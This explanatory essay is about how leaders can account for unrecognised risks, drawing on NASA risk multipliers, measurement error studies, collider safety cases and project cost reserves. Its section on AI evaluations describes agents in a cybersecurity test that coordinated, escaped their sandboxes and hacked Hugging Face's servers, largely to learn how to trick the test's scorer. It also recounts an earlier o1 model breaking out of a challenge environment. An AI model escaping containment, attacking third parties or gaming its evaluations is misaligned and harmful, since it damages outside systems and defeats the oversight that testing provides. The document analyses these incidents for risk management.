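# Decision procedures for leaders who know that unrecognised risks probably exist

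## What is an unrecognised risk, and why can testing not rule one out?

People who run hazardous projects have to decide whether to release a system, restrict it or hold it back. The head of a space programme faces this choice before a launch, and the head of an AI company faces it before releasing a new model. By then, staff have normally listed the ways the system could do harm and estimated how likely each one is. The leader also has good reason to think the list is incomplete, because the system is new, earlier systems failed in ways that were not on their lists, and the staff could list only the risks they had thought of. Waiting for a complete list would not solve the problem, since nobody can tell when a list is complete.

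A *known risk* is a danger that the institution has listed and estimated with reasonable accuracy. An *underappreciated risk* is a danger that someone has noticed but whose likelihood or severity the institution badly underestimates. An *unknown risk* is on nobody's list when the leader decides. Underappreciated and unknown risks together make up *unrecognised risk*. A single term for both is useful because the leader cannot tell them apart when deciding, and both make the official risk total too low.

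In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can measure the probabilities, as with dice, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. Someone facing Knight's uncertainty may still know what might happen and lack only the odds. By 1968, engineers and officers in the American aerospace and defence industry were using "unknown unknowns", or "unk-unks", for events that nobody had thought of. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002, in reply to a question about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction.

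An unknown risk is always unknown to particular people. An engineer may have seen a fault that the board has never heard of, and people in another trade may have dealt with the same fault for years. The same danger can therefore be unknown to the board, underappreciated by the company and familiar to outsiders.

### The term that a risk assessment leaves out

Probabilistic risk assessment is a common way to turn a list of dangers into a number. Analysts write down accident scenarios, work out which failures each one requires, estimate the probability of each scenario and add up the probabilities. They then give the sum to a leader, who compares it with a safety threshold, the highest total probability of a given harm that the leader will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent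 continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

The real risk R has two parts:

R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) + u

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of harm through the n listed scenarios (small enough that overlaps between them don't matter), and u is the probability of harm through everything not on the list. The assessment estimates only the bracket, so anyone who compares that estimate with the threshold is treating u as zero, usually without an argument for doing so. Unknown risks are part of u, while underappreciated risks are in the bracket with estimates that are far too low.

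Suppose an assessment lists five scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their sum is 1 in 2,000, well below the project's threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the risk multiplier K, which is total risk divided by known risk, is 5, then the real figure is 1 in 400 and the project exceeds its threshold, but the assessment looks the same as it would if K were 1. When a technology has a long record, analysts can work out K afterwards by comparing accidents with predictions, but at the time of the decision they can only guess it.

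Massie and Morris, who both worked on hazard analysis for NASA, explain in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm* that risk models have a blind spot because assessors cannot include what they do not know. They note that engineers can add margins to cover the gap, but that some programmes cannot accommodate the extra mass or cost, and so leave the unknown unknowns "to reveal themselves in due time".

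Their two examples are the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and they attribute both to things that the engineers did not know they did not know. On the definitions above, these look more like underappreciated risks than unknown ones, because people had identified both hazards but underestimated them. The astronaut Frank Borman told the US Senate that the Apollo programme had studied fire in flight at length and had a procedure for it, yet nobody had classified the fatal ground test, in pure oxygen, as hazardous. Columbia's engineers had considered strikes by foam debris but did not think a hole in the wing's leading edge was credible. Tests after the accident produced a hole measuring 16 by 17 inches.

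### What an evaluation of an AI model can establish

A *frontier model* is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. Its developer runs *evaluations*, structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, and acts on the results under a *safety framework*, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which accompanied two models in September 2024, is an early example. At the time, OpenAI tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It scored each from low to critical, and could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

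This differs from the aviation rule because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, AI developers mostly set thresholds for capability, which they use as a proxy for risk, without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. A danger outside the tracked categories still gets no score.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the developer cannot be sure even about the dangers that it does test for. They started from the point that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers having found the way to bring it out. There is no principled method for telling which explanation is correct.

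Their main example comes from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, so anyone who had treated 5% as the upper limit would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had the same difficulty with the o1 models. OpenAI recorded that METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the models' capabilities, partly because a little work on the scaffolding had substantially improved their performance.

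An evaluation score is thus a lower bound on what a model can do, and the gap between it and the upper bound is unknown. That gap can grow after the test, because users may add tools, computing time or further training that the testers never tried. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will also probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but the score may not predict its performance on the tasks real attackers choose, which are not drawn from the set.

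It is even harder to establish what a model tends to do than what it can do. Evaluators sometimes build honeypots, situations in which a model could cause harm apparently unobserved. Harmful behaviour in a honeypot reveals a fault, but a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for deliberate misuse by people. If testers are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, their tests could set a usable upper bound on what those attackers could achieve. Testers may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. The bound would hold only while the model's weights (the numbers that define it) stayed out of the attackers' hands, and only if the testers had thought of every route an attacker might take. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that the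 evaluations of their day missed important routes.

That last condition raises the problem of the incomplete list again. In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues describe systematically identifying harmful events as an open problem when some of those events have no historical precedent. Older industries rely on accident records. AI incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent whatever drew public attention, and no database can include incidents that have not happened yet. Process engineers have structured brainstorming methods, but these were developed for bounded systems with predictable behaviour. Catalogues of AI risks help to reduce blind spots but can give a misleading sense of completeness. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that most assessments looked at single models in isolation and that tests of many models interacting remained underdeveloped,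 a point that soon became relevant.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes novel failures in a model built to work alone for long periods. Pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. Staff saw them only during limited internal use, and paused access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

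### The Hugging Face break-in

A day later OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, in which AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) broke out of one of its tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

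The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To succeed, an agent must attack a program and bring back a hidden string called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. But the sandboxes were connected to Artifactory, a service for installing software packages. On 8 July an agent that was stuck on its task used Artifactory to leave messages for other agents. Agents then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and by 13 July had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

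Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

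There is some case for calling this episode an unknown risk. OpenAI's technical report described it as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Nobody had reported the software flaws involved, and OpenAI knew of no earlier case in which a collective of agents had mounted an unauthorised attack. A curator at the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, also found part of the episode unexpected. People had long predicted ruthless behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals, the curator wrote, but the curator had not foreseen agents recruiting others that had nearly used up their budgets.

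There is written evidence against this. Almost two years earlier, in the *o1 system card*, OpenAI had described a model facing a hacking challenge that a bug had made impossible. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, started its own modified copy of the challenge and read the flag from the logs. OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and said its infrastructure had remained secure, but also wrote that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", that is, gathering resources as a means to whatever goal one has. It scored the model low on both cybersecurity and autonomy.

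Outsiders had seen such things even earlier. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) quotes the head of the security firm Horizon3.ai on an agent that got out of a home network in 2019 and began scanning other systems. The word "rare" also doesn't fit well with what came next. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour that METR had recently documented across all the major AI companies.

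The passage from 2024 calls for caution because it was picked out in hindsight. Developers publish many curious observations about their models, most of which lead to nothing, and this one stands out now because of what happened in 2026. The events of the preceding weeks are less open to this objection. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board on Artifactory and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July the security team closed several holes, but the leaders in charge of the response did not realise that the board existed or understand what it meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI is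 the only source for these events because its agreement with the outside investigators excluded questions about safeguards.

So the break-in was mainly an underappreciated risk, though parts of it were unknown. OpenAI had built controls against unauthorised network traffic from its sandboxes, but designed them for a weaker threat. The message board was still effectively unknown to the leaders handling the July outage.

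Whether a risk counts as unrecognised also depends on how specifically one describes it. A list of risks written in 2024 could have included "Agents will leave their test environment to get a better score", but it could hardly have included "Agents will pass messages in the directory names of a package manager". Even the broader entry would not have been easy to use, because an assessor would have had to estimate its probability from one benign episode.

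## How far have official risk estimates fallen short of the real risk?

Rockets and nuclear reactors have accident records long enough for analysts to work out K, the ratio of total risk to known risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* calculates K for both, in a study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett that NASA funded. NASA's managers already kept reserves for cost and weight, but nothing required them to leave a margin between the calculated probability of losing a crew and the safety threshold. In its 2014 report, the agency's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected to the lack of a required margin and warned that the real risk of the next crewed launcher could be much higher than the calculated one, especially on early flights.

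### The Space Shuttle

In 1982, a year after the Shuttle first flew, the consultants J. H. Wiggins Co. used engineering judgement to estimate the probability of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. NASA's official prediction was even lower, at one failure in 100,000 launches, according to an essay in Fast Company (2024). In 1983 R. K. Weatherwax, at another consultancy, made more use of failure data and put the risk at about 1 in 35.

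In 2011 Teri Hamlin and colleagues published *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a retrospective estimate of the shuttle's risk. Their model drew on thirty years of flights, including the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and they adjusted it to the design that flew at each stage. They estimated the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. The 1982 estimate was therefore too low by a factor of between 80 and 800.

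Most of that gap comes from poor assessment, which K is not meant to measure. K compares the total risk with what a thorough assessment could have found at the time. Nobody had made one before the first flight, so Benjamin reconstructed one from Hamlin's list of accident scenarios, assuming that neither accident had happened. He kept most of the list unchanged. For the two hazards behind the accidents, debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, he used the much lower present-day values of 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500. This reduced the total from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42.

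On those figures, K was about 3.5 at the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues estimated it at about 5 just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and at about 3 before the 87th.

The total risk rose as well as fell in between. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and a change to the boosters' nose caps roughly halved what remained. Then NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's insulating foam, to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator. More foam came off and hit the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a later NASA paper with the same main title, concluded that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps and could rise when managers traded safety margin for performance.

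The hazard that destroyed Challenger, like Columbia's foam strikes, was underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before 1986 that O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, could fail in the cold. Benjamin and colleagues blame inadequately validated models and overconfidence after earlier successes. They think testing had removed most unknown risks before the first flight, because the launcher drew heavily on the older Titan rocket. The Shuttle's K therefore mainly measures underappreciated risk.

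### Rockets and reactors

Other launchers had many more failures. The study covers nineteen systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them flew at least five times, and of their first five launches, 75 in all, 21 failed, or 28%. Of all 3,665 launches, 251 failed, or 7%.

The fourfold difference is larger than K because engineers also reduce the known risks as a system matures, typically by half. Allowing for that would give an average K of about 2, or somewhat more, since the 7% includes the early failures.

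Benjamin and colleagues examined three families of rocket in more detail. Most had never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so there was no model to apply retrospectively to the early flights. The researchers instead counted how many launches each family took to reach ten failures. Atlas, an American rocket of the early Cold War, had its first ten within 19 flights, a failure rate of 53%. The researchers then used each family's later record to infer how much of its early failure rate came from known risks.

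For the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, total risk at the start was about 10 times known risk. The ratio was about 3 for Atlas. It was close to 1 for Delta, apparently because Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten first-year launches, so Delta's engineers already knew about many of the dangers that might otherwise have surprised them.

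In all these programmes, and in the Shuttle's, the total risk fell at about the same rate over the early flights:

P(n) = P₀ × e^(−0.018n)

Here P₀ is the initial probability of loss and n is the number of flights. P₀ ranged from 0.72 for Soyuz and Molniya to 0.13 for the Shuttle, but in each case the risk halved after about 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this common rate to a common policy of finding and removing the cause of each failure before carrying on. Without such repairs, there would be no reason to expect the same improvement after 40 flights.

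In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first modern full-scale risk assessment, estimated that a commercial nuclear reactor would suffer a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate at that point was about ten times the prediction.

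According to Benjamin and colleagues, the 1975 assessment missed what went wrong in two of the three cases. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a shortcoming the assessors had not considered when estimating the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl the operators took wrong actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover.

The study also uses some looser evidence. Reliability data showed early failure rates up to 12 times the mature rate for aircraft parts and electrical equipment, and up to 6 times for US Army systems. The study halves both ratios to allow for better technology, which gives K values of 6 and 3. The halving is based on the fall in the Shuttle's known risks, so these values are only partly independent of the Shuttle's. A method for estimating human error puts the effect of a constant shortage of time at a factor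 of five, which is evidence about the cause of unrecognised risk but does not measure K.

### The margin rule

If the real risk is K times the estimate, then K times the estimate must stay within the safety threshold. Rearranged, this gives the study's rule:

known risk ≤ safety threshold ÷ K

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100 and K is 5. The estimate must then be 1 in 500 or better.

NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014) works through the same example but tightens the requirement as experience grows. By about the 125th flight, the unrecognised risks should have been discovered and the known ones should have halved, so the estimate would have to reach 1 in 1,000.

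A manager picks K from a table based on features of the project that are observable before the first flight, such as schedule pressure and the novelty of the design. "New technology" here includes combining existing technologies in a new way and scaling a design beyond its engineers' experience.

| K | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no margin) | At least 125 flights or cycles of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights |
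| About 2 | New system without significantly new technology; mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 3 | New technology with moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least level with safety, and somewhat hierarchical management; or new technology with significant time pressure, but safety first and inclusive management | Atlas, first 75 flights; the Shuttle, had it flown from the start with the improvements made after Columbia |
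| About 5 | New technology; significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least level with safety; hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; reactors and human-error data in support |
| Up to 10 | New technology well beyond existing knowledge; extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management | Soyuz/Molniya, first 75 flights |

Benjamin and colleagues argue that the correction should be a multiple of the known risk because good safety measures usually protect against more than the danger that prompted them. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same photographs would show damage from meteoroids and space debris. Work that lowers known risk should therefore lower unrecognised risk too. A fixed addition would make more sense if hazards nobody has thought of were just as likely in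 a project with a low estimate as in one with a high estimate. Benjamin and colleagues concede that their argument fails when engineers fix only the exact scenario on the list, and a manager under pressure to meet a risk target has some incentive to settle for such fixes.

Another problem is that the margin cancels out if the threshold is itself calculated from known risk. In one example, NASA multiplies the Shuttle's early known risk of 0.02 by a K of 2 to get an achievable threshold of 0.04 for a new vehicle. Dividing by K again brings the requirement back to 0.02, so the new vehicle only has to match the Shuttle's known risk. The rule is useful only if someone first sets the threshold according to how much harm is tolerable.

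### How well the figures hold up

The Shuttle figures depend on a hindsight judgement about what a careful analyst would have believed in 1981. Benjamin assumed that this analyst would have underestimated two hazards and got everything else right. Weatherwax's 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 is at least close to the reconstructed 1 in 42, though the totals could be close even if the estimates for individual hazards differ.

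The retrospective total is itself a model's estimate. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of flying 24 times without losing a crew, as the Shuttle did, would have been about 12%. That is too high to rule out the estimate, but the true risk may have been lower. It could also have been higher, because Hamlin's model could include only the hazards that people had recognised by 2011. Any hazards that never came to light are missing from both figures in the ratio.

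For the rockets, it is hard to decide which risks counted as known. The study treats the risk that remained after the early failures had stopped as the known risk, so a fault that engineers knew about but had not yet fixed would be counted as unrecognised. Small choices in the analysis also change the result. The study gives Atlas a ratio of 3 and the Shuttle 5, while NASA, using the same data, describes the two as about the same. Delta's ratio was close to 1, but the table assigns K = 2 to projects like it. NASA's handbook says that the example is meant to illustrate "a method and manner of thinking", and that other readings of the data may be equally valid.

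The reactor comparison rests on three accidents. The predicted rate implies about 0.75 core melts in 15,080 reactor-years. A standard 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the record is compatible with any K (the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted one) from roughly 0.8 to 12. The prediction was also for American reactors, but two of the accidents happened elsewhere, one of them in a very different Soviet design.

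Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as a single accident because one event set off all its core melts. Counting the three melts separately would raise K from 4 to nearly 7. They also class Fukushima as a known risk, arguing that one accident of this type could have been very bad luck, though they admit that some people would call the risk underappreciated. This classification supports their claim that the 1975 assessors got the known risks about right, because it means that known risks caused one core melt in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. Without Fukushima, there would be no core melts from known risks, and the record would be little help in judging the estimate.

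Users of the table are most likely to go wrong by ignoring the study's limits on when the factors apply. The known risk must come from a full assessment and be in line with results for similar systems with a long operating record. The factors do not apply when assessors knowingly left out important sources of risk. For example, multiplying the Wiggins estimate of 1 in 1,000 by 5 gives 1 in 200, which is still about seventeen times too low. None of the systems in the study resembles an AI model, and the study gives no value of K for one.

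Even where the table applies, K is a best estimate, not a cautious one. NASA aims for 70% confidence that its cost reserves will be enough, but it considered unrecognised risk too uncertain for a high-confidence figure. The real risk of a project that only just satisfies the rule may well be over the threshold.

Strong evidence from several countries and more than one industry shows that new systems are more dangerous than their assessments indicate. But the evidence for any particular K is weak enough that a manager could defend 3 or 10 for the same project without contradicting the data.

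### Error bars that were too narrow

K is hard to estimate because accidents are rare. Physical measurements are much more plentiful. Physicists publish a measured value with an error bar, which is their estimate of how far off it might be. Later measurements with better instruments show the actual error.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) that newer, more precise values for constants such as the speed of light often lay outside the error bars of the older ones. Between 1935 and 1941, for example, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one physicists accept today, so agreement among experts did not make their error bars trustworthy.

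Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, extended the comparison to 340 pairs of old and new measurements in particle and nuclear physics. For each pair he calculated

x = (a − A) ÷ Δ

where A is the old value, Δ is its stated standard error, and a is the new value, which he took as the truth. In 1961 the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.510999, so x was 3.3.

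x exceeded 2 in 15 to 30% of cases, compared with about 5% if the errors had followed a bell curve. It exceeded 4 in about 5% of cases, some 700 times as often as a bell curve would predict. Shlyakhter found a similar pattern in repeated measurements, requested by lawyers for a court case, of uranium in the soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio.

Forecasts were worse. He examined United Nations projections, made in the early 1970s, of national populations in 1985, and US government projections of energy production and use in 1990. He treated the range between the forecasters' low and high figures as an error bar. The energy projections made in 1987 were closer to the truth than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the actual figures fell outside them about as often.

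Physicists did not become better judges of their own errors with practice either. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) tracked successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives before it decays. The values moved closer to the truth over the years, but the errors did not shrink relative to the stated error bars.

The correction that he proposed starts from the idea that experts misjudge their own uncertainty by an amount that varies from case to case. A parameter, u, measures how much it varies. When u is 0 the error bars are right and the bell curve holds. When u is 1 or more, the chance that the truth lies more than x error bars away (for x of 3 or above) is roughly

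e^(−x ÷ (0.7u + 0.6))

Physical measurements fit a u of about 1, and the population and energy forecasts fit a u of about 3. Under the bell curve, a range that is 95% sure to include the truth extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With u = 1 it has to extend 3.8 standard errors, which makes it about twice as wide. With u = 3 the formula gives about 8, which makes it four times as wide. This widening is the inflation factor. To apply it, an analyst finds a set of old estimates similar to the new one, works out u from how they turned out, and widens the new range accordingly.

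Shlyakhter acknowledged that the historical data are usually only partly relevant. He advised analysts to apply the factor last and state it openly so that others could remove it. He also noted that data on past misunderstandings cannot prevent a new misunderstanding of a significantly different situation.

His figures probably understate the problem, because he discarded the most extreme cases. He left out physical measurements that were wrong by ten or more error bars, as probable blunders. He also left out about a quarter of the energy projections, which missed by more than 100 times the stated uncertainty. Excluding these cases makes sense for fitting a curve, but a leader who relies on an estimate is exposed to blunders as well as to ordinary overconfidence.

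These results don't give a value for K, because they concern the width of a range and K concerns a probability of harm. But the less likely the experts thought an error was, the more they underestimated its probability, which suggests that no single multiplier can be right for every estimate. At two error bars, surprises were three to six times as common as the stated uncertainty implied, and at four they were 700 times as common.

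### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reached a similar conclusion by logic alone. An expert who reports a probability of disaster is really reporting what the probability would be if the argument behind it were sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

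The expert's figure is P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument holds. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given such a flaw, then the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe. The real probability would be about a thousand times the reported one, and almost all of it would come from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

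The same two figures would barely change the larger probabilities in NASA's study, because one in a million is negligible beside 1 in 500. A K of 5 turns an estimate of 1 in 500 into a real risk of 1 in 100. An increase that large would require something like a 10% chance that the assessment is badly flawed and an 8% chance of loss if it is, which are not absurd numbers for a new rocket.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the experts' work is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite research on medical journals, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

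"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where a risk estimate may be flawed. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two teams' software used different units. The model may omit something. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the error, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within.

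The main example is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State was that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. A key part of the collider's safety case was a calculation of about 30 steps, which put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated limit.

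The safety case did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, their estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The safety case's conclusion held up despite its faulty argument, but the collider had already been running for five years by then.

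The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was black holes. Physicists published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety analysis, put it at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Ord and colleagues instead asked what one would have to believe for the experiment to be acceptable. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

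A flaw in a mid-range estimate could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower than reported as higher. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, the real risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

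They also accept that their own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that one should take reported figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

An assessor can shrink the second half of the formula by adding independent arguments, since they would all have to be wrong at once. The black-hole analysis used three. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have been trapped in the Earth. The third was that the fast-growing kind would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Having other people replicate the calculations also helps.

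P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the reasoning fails, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it, and the 1 in 1,000 in their example is only an illustration. The formula can therefore show that a very small estimate is unreliable without providing a better one. NASA's multipliers have the advantage of coming from real accidents, but they exist only for technologies that have already had accidents.

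## How do institutions set money aside for the unforeseen?

Project managers and insurers usually keep money in reserve when they suspect that their list of risks is incomplete. They have much more experience to draw on, because cost overruns are far more common than the accidents behind NASA's multipliers.

Large projects often set aside two funds for risk. *Contingency* pays for risks on the project's list. If planners see a one-in-four chance of hitting an uncharted gas main, and moving it would cost £2 million, they add £500,000 to this fund. The project manager controls the money and expects to spend most of it. *Management reserve* pays for events that nobody listed. The sponsor or another body above the project holds it, and the project manager has to ask for it. Strictly speaking, only management reserve is a reserve, because a reserve is money set aside for events that nobody can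 name in advance.

Planners can calculate contingency from their list of risks by multiplying each risk's cost by its likelihood and adding up the results, or by simulating thousands of possible outcomes. The list doesn't help them decide how large the management reserve should be.

### Reading a reserve off past overruns

*Reference class forecasting* avoids this problem by ignoring the list. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that planners go wrong by concentrating on the details of their own project (the inside view) and neglecting how similar projects turned out (the outside view). Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large projects, turned this idea into a procedure, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) describe in their *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*.

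The forecaster collects at least 20 or 30 comparable finished projects and calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate. Plotting these overruns from smallest to largest shows what share of projects stayed within any given percentage. The sponsor then decides what chance of exceeding the budget is acceptable. If that chance is 20%, the forecaster finds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within and adds that percentage, called the uplift, to the new project's base estimate. The forecaster may then adjust the uplift if the new project is more or less risky than the past ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that this adjustment can make the estimate too optimistic again unless objective evidence supports it.

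The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Its first use, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), was on a proposed second line of the Edinburgh tram. The promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had added 25% for contingency and optimism, making about £319 million. The department's reference class held 46 rail projects. In 2020 its consultants enlarged the class to 355 and published new uplifts in the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), with separate figures for earlier stages of planning. Applied to the same £255 million, the two sets give these budgets:

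| Uplifts for rail | 50% chance of exceeding the budget | 20% chance of exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 40%: £357m | 57%: £400m |
| 2020, at final approval | 19%: £303m | 60%: £408m |
| 2020, at outline business case | 19%: £303m | 77%: £451m |
| 2020, at the earliest business case | 19%: £303m | 121%: £564m |

The promoters' £319 million was more likely than not to be too little on the 2004 figures, but had a slightly better than even chance of being enough on the 2020 figures. The larger reference class made cost estimates for typical rail projects look less optimistic, while the bad cases remained about as bad as before.

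Past overruns include the cost of every surprise, so an uplift based on them covers both listed and unlisted risks. Suppose the tram's planners had listed £30 million of risks. A 57% uplift comes to £145 million, which would leave £115 million for risks they had not listed. Adding the full uplift on top of the contingency would count the listed risks twice, so the consultants apply it only to the base cost.

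The uplifts for the two earlier stages seem less reliable than the others. The uplift for a 20% risk is 17 percentage points higher at the outline business case than at final approval, and 61 points higher at the earliest business case. These differences are exactly the same for rail, for roads, and for bridges and tunnels, which suggests the consultants added a common allowance to each class rather than measuring the early stages separately.

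### What happened in Edinburgh

The tram that Edinburgh eventually built went far over budget, but this doesn't show that the method failed, because the planners had argued successfully for removing the uplift before the council approved the project.

The tram's planners began by classing it as "standard" civil engineering in 2005, which lowered the starting uplift from 66% to 44%. Official guidance treated light rail as "non-standard". The evidence for the standard figure came from three English road projects, and roads overrun less than railways. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) records that, in the 2004 tables, a sponsor willing to accept an even chance of an overrun needed to add 15% for a road and 40% for a railway.

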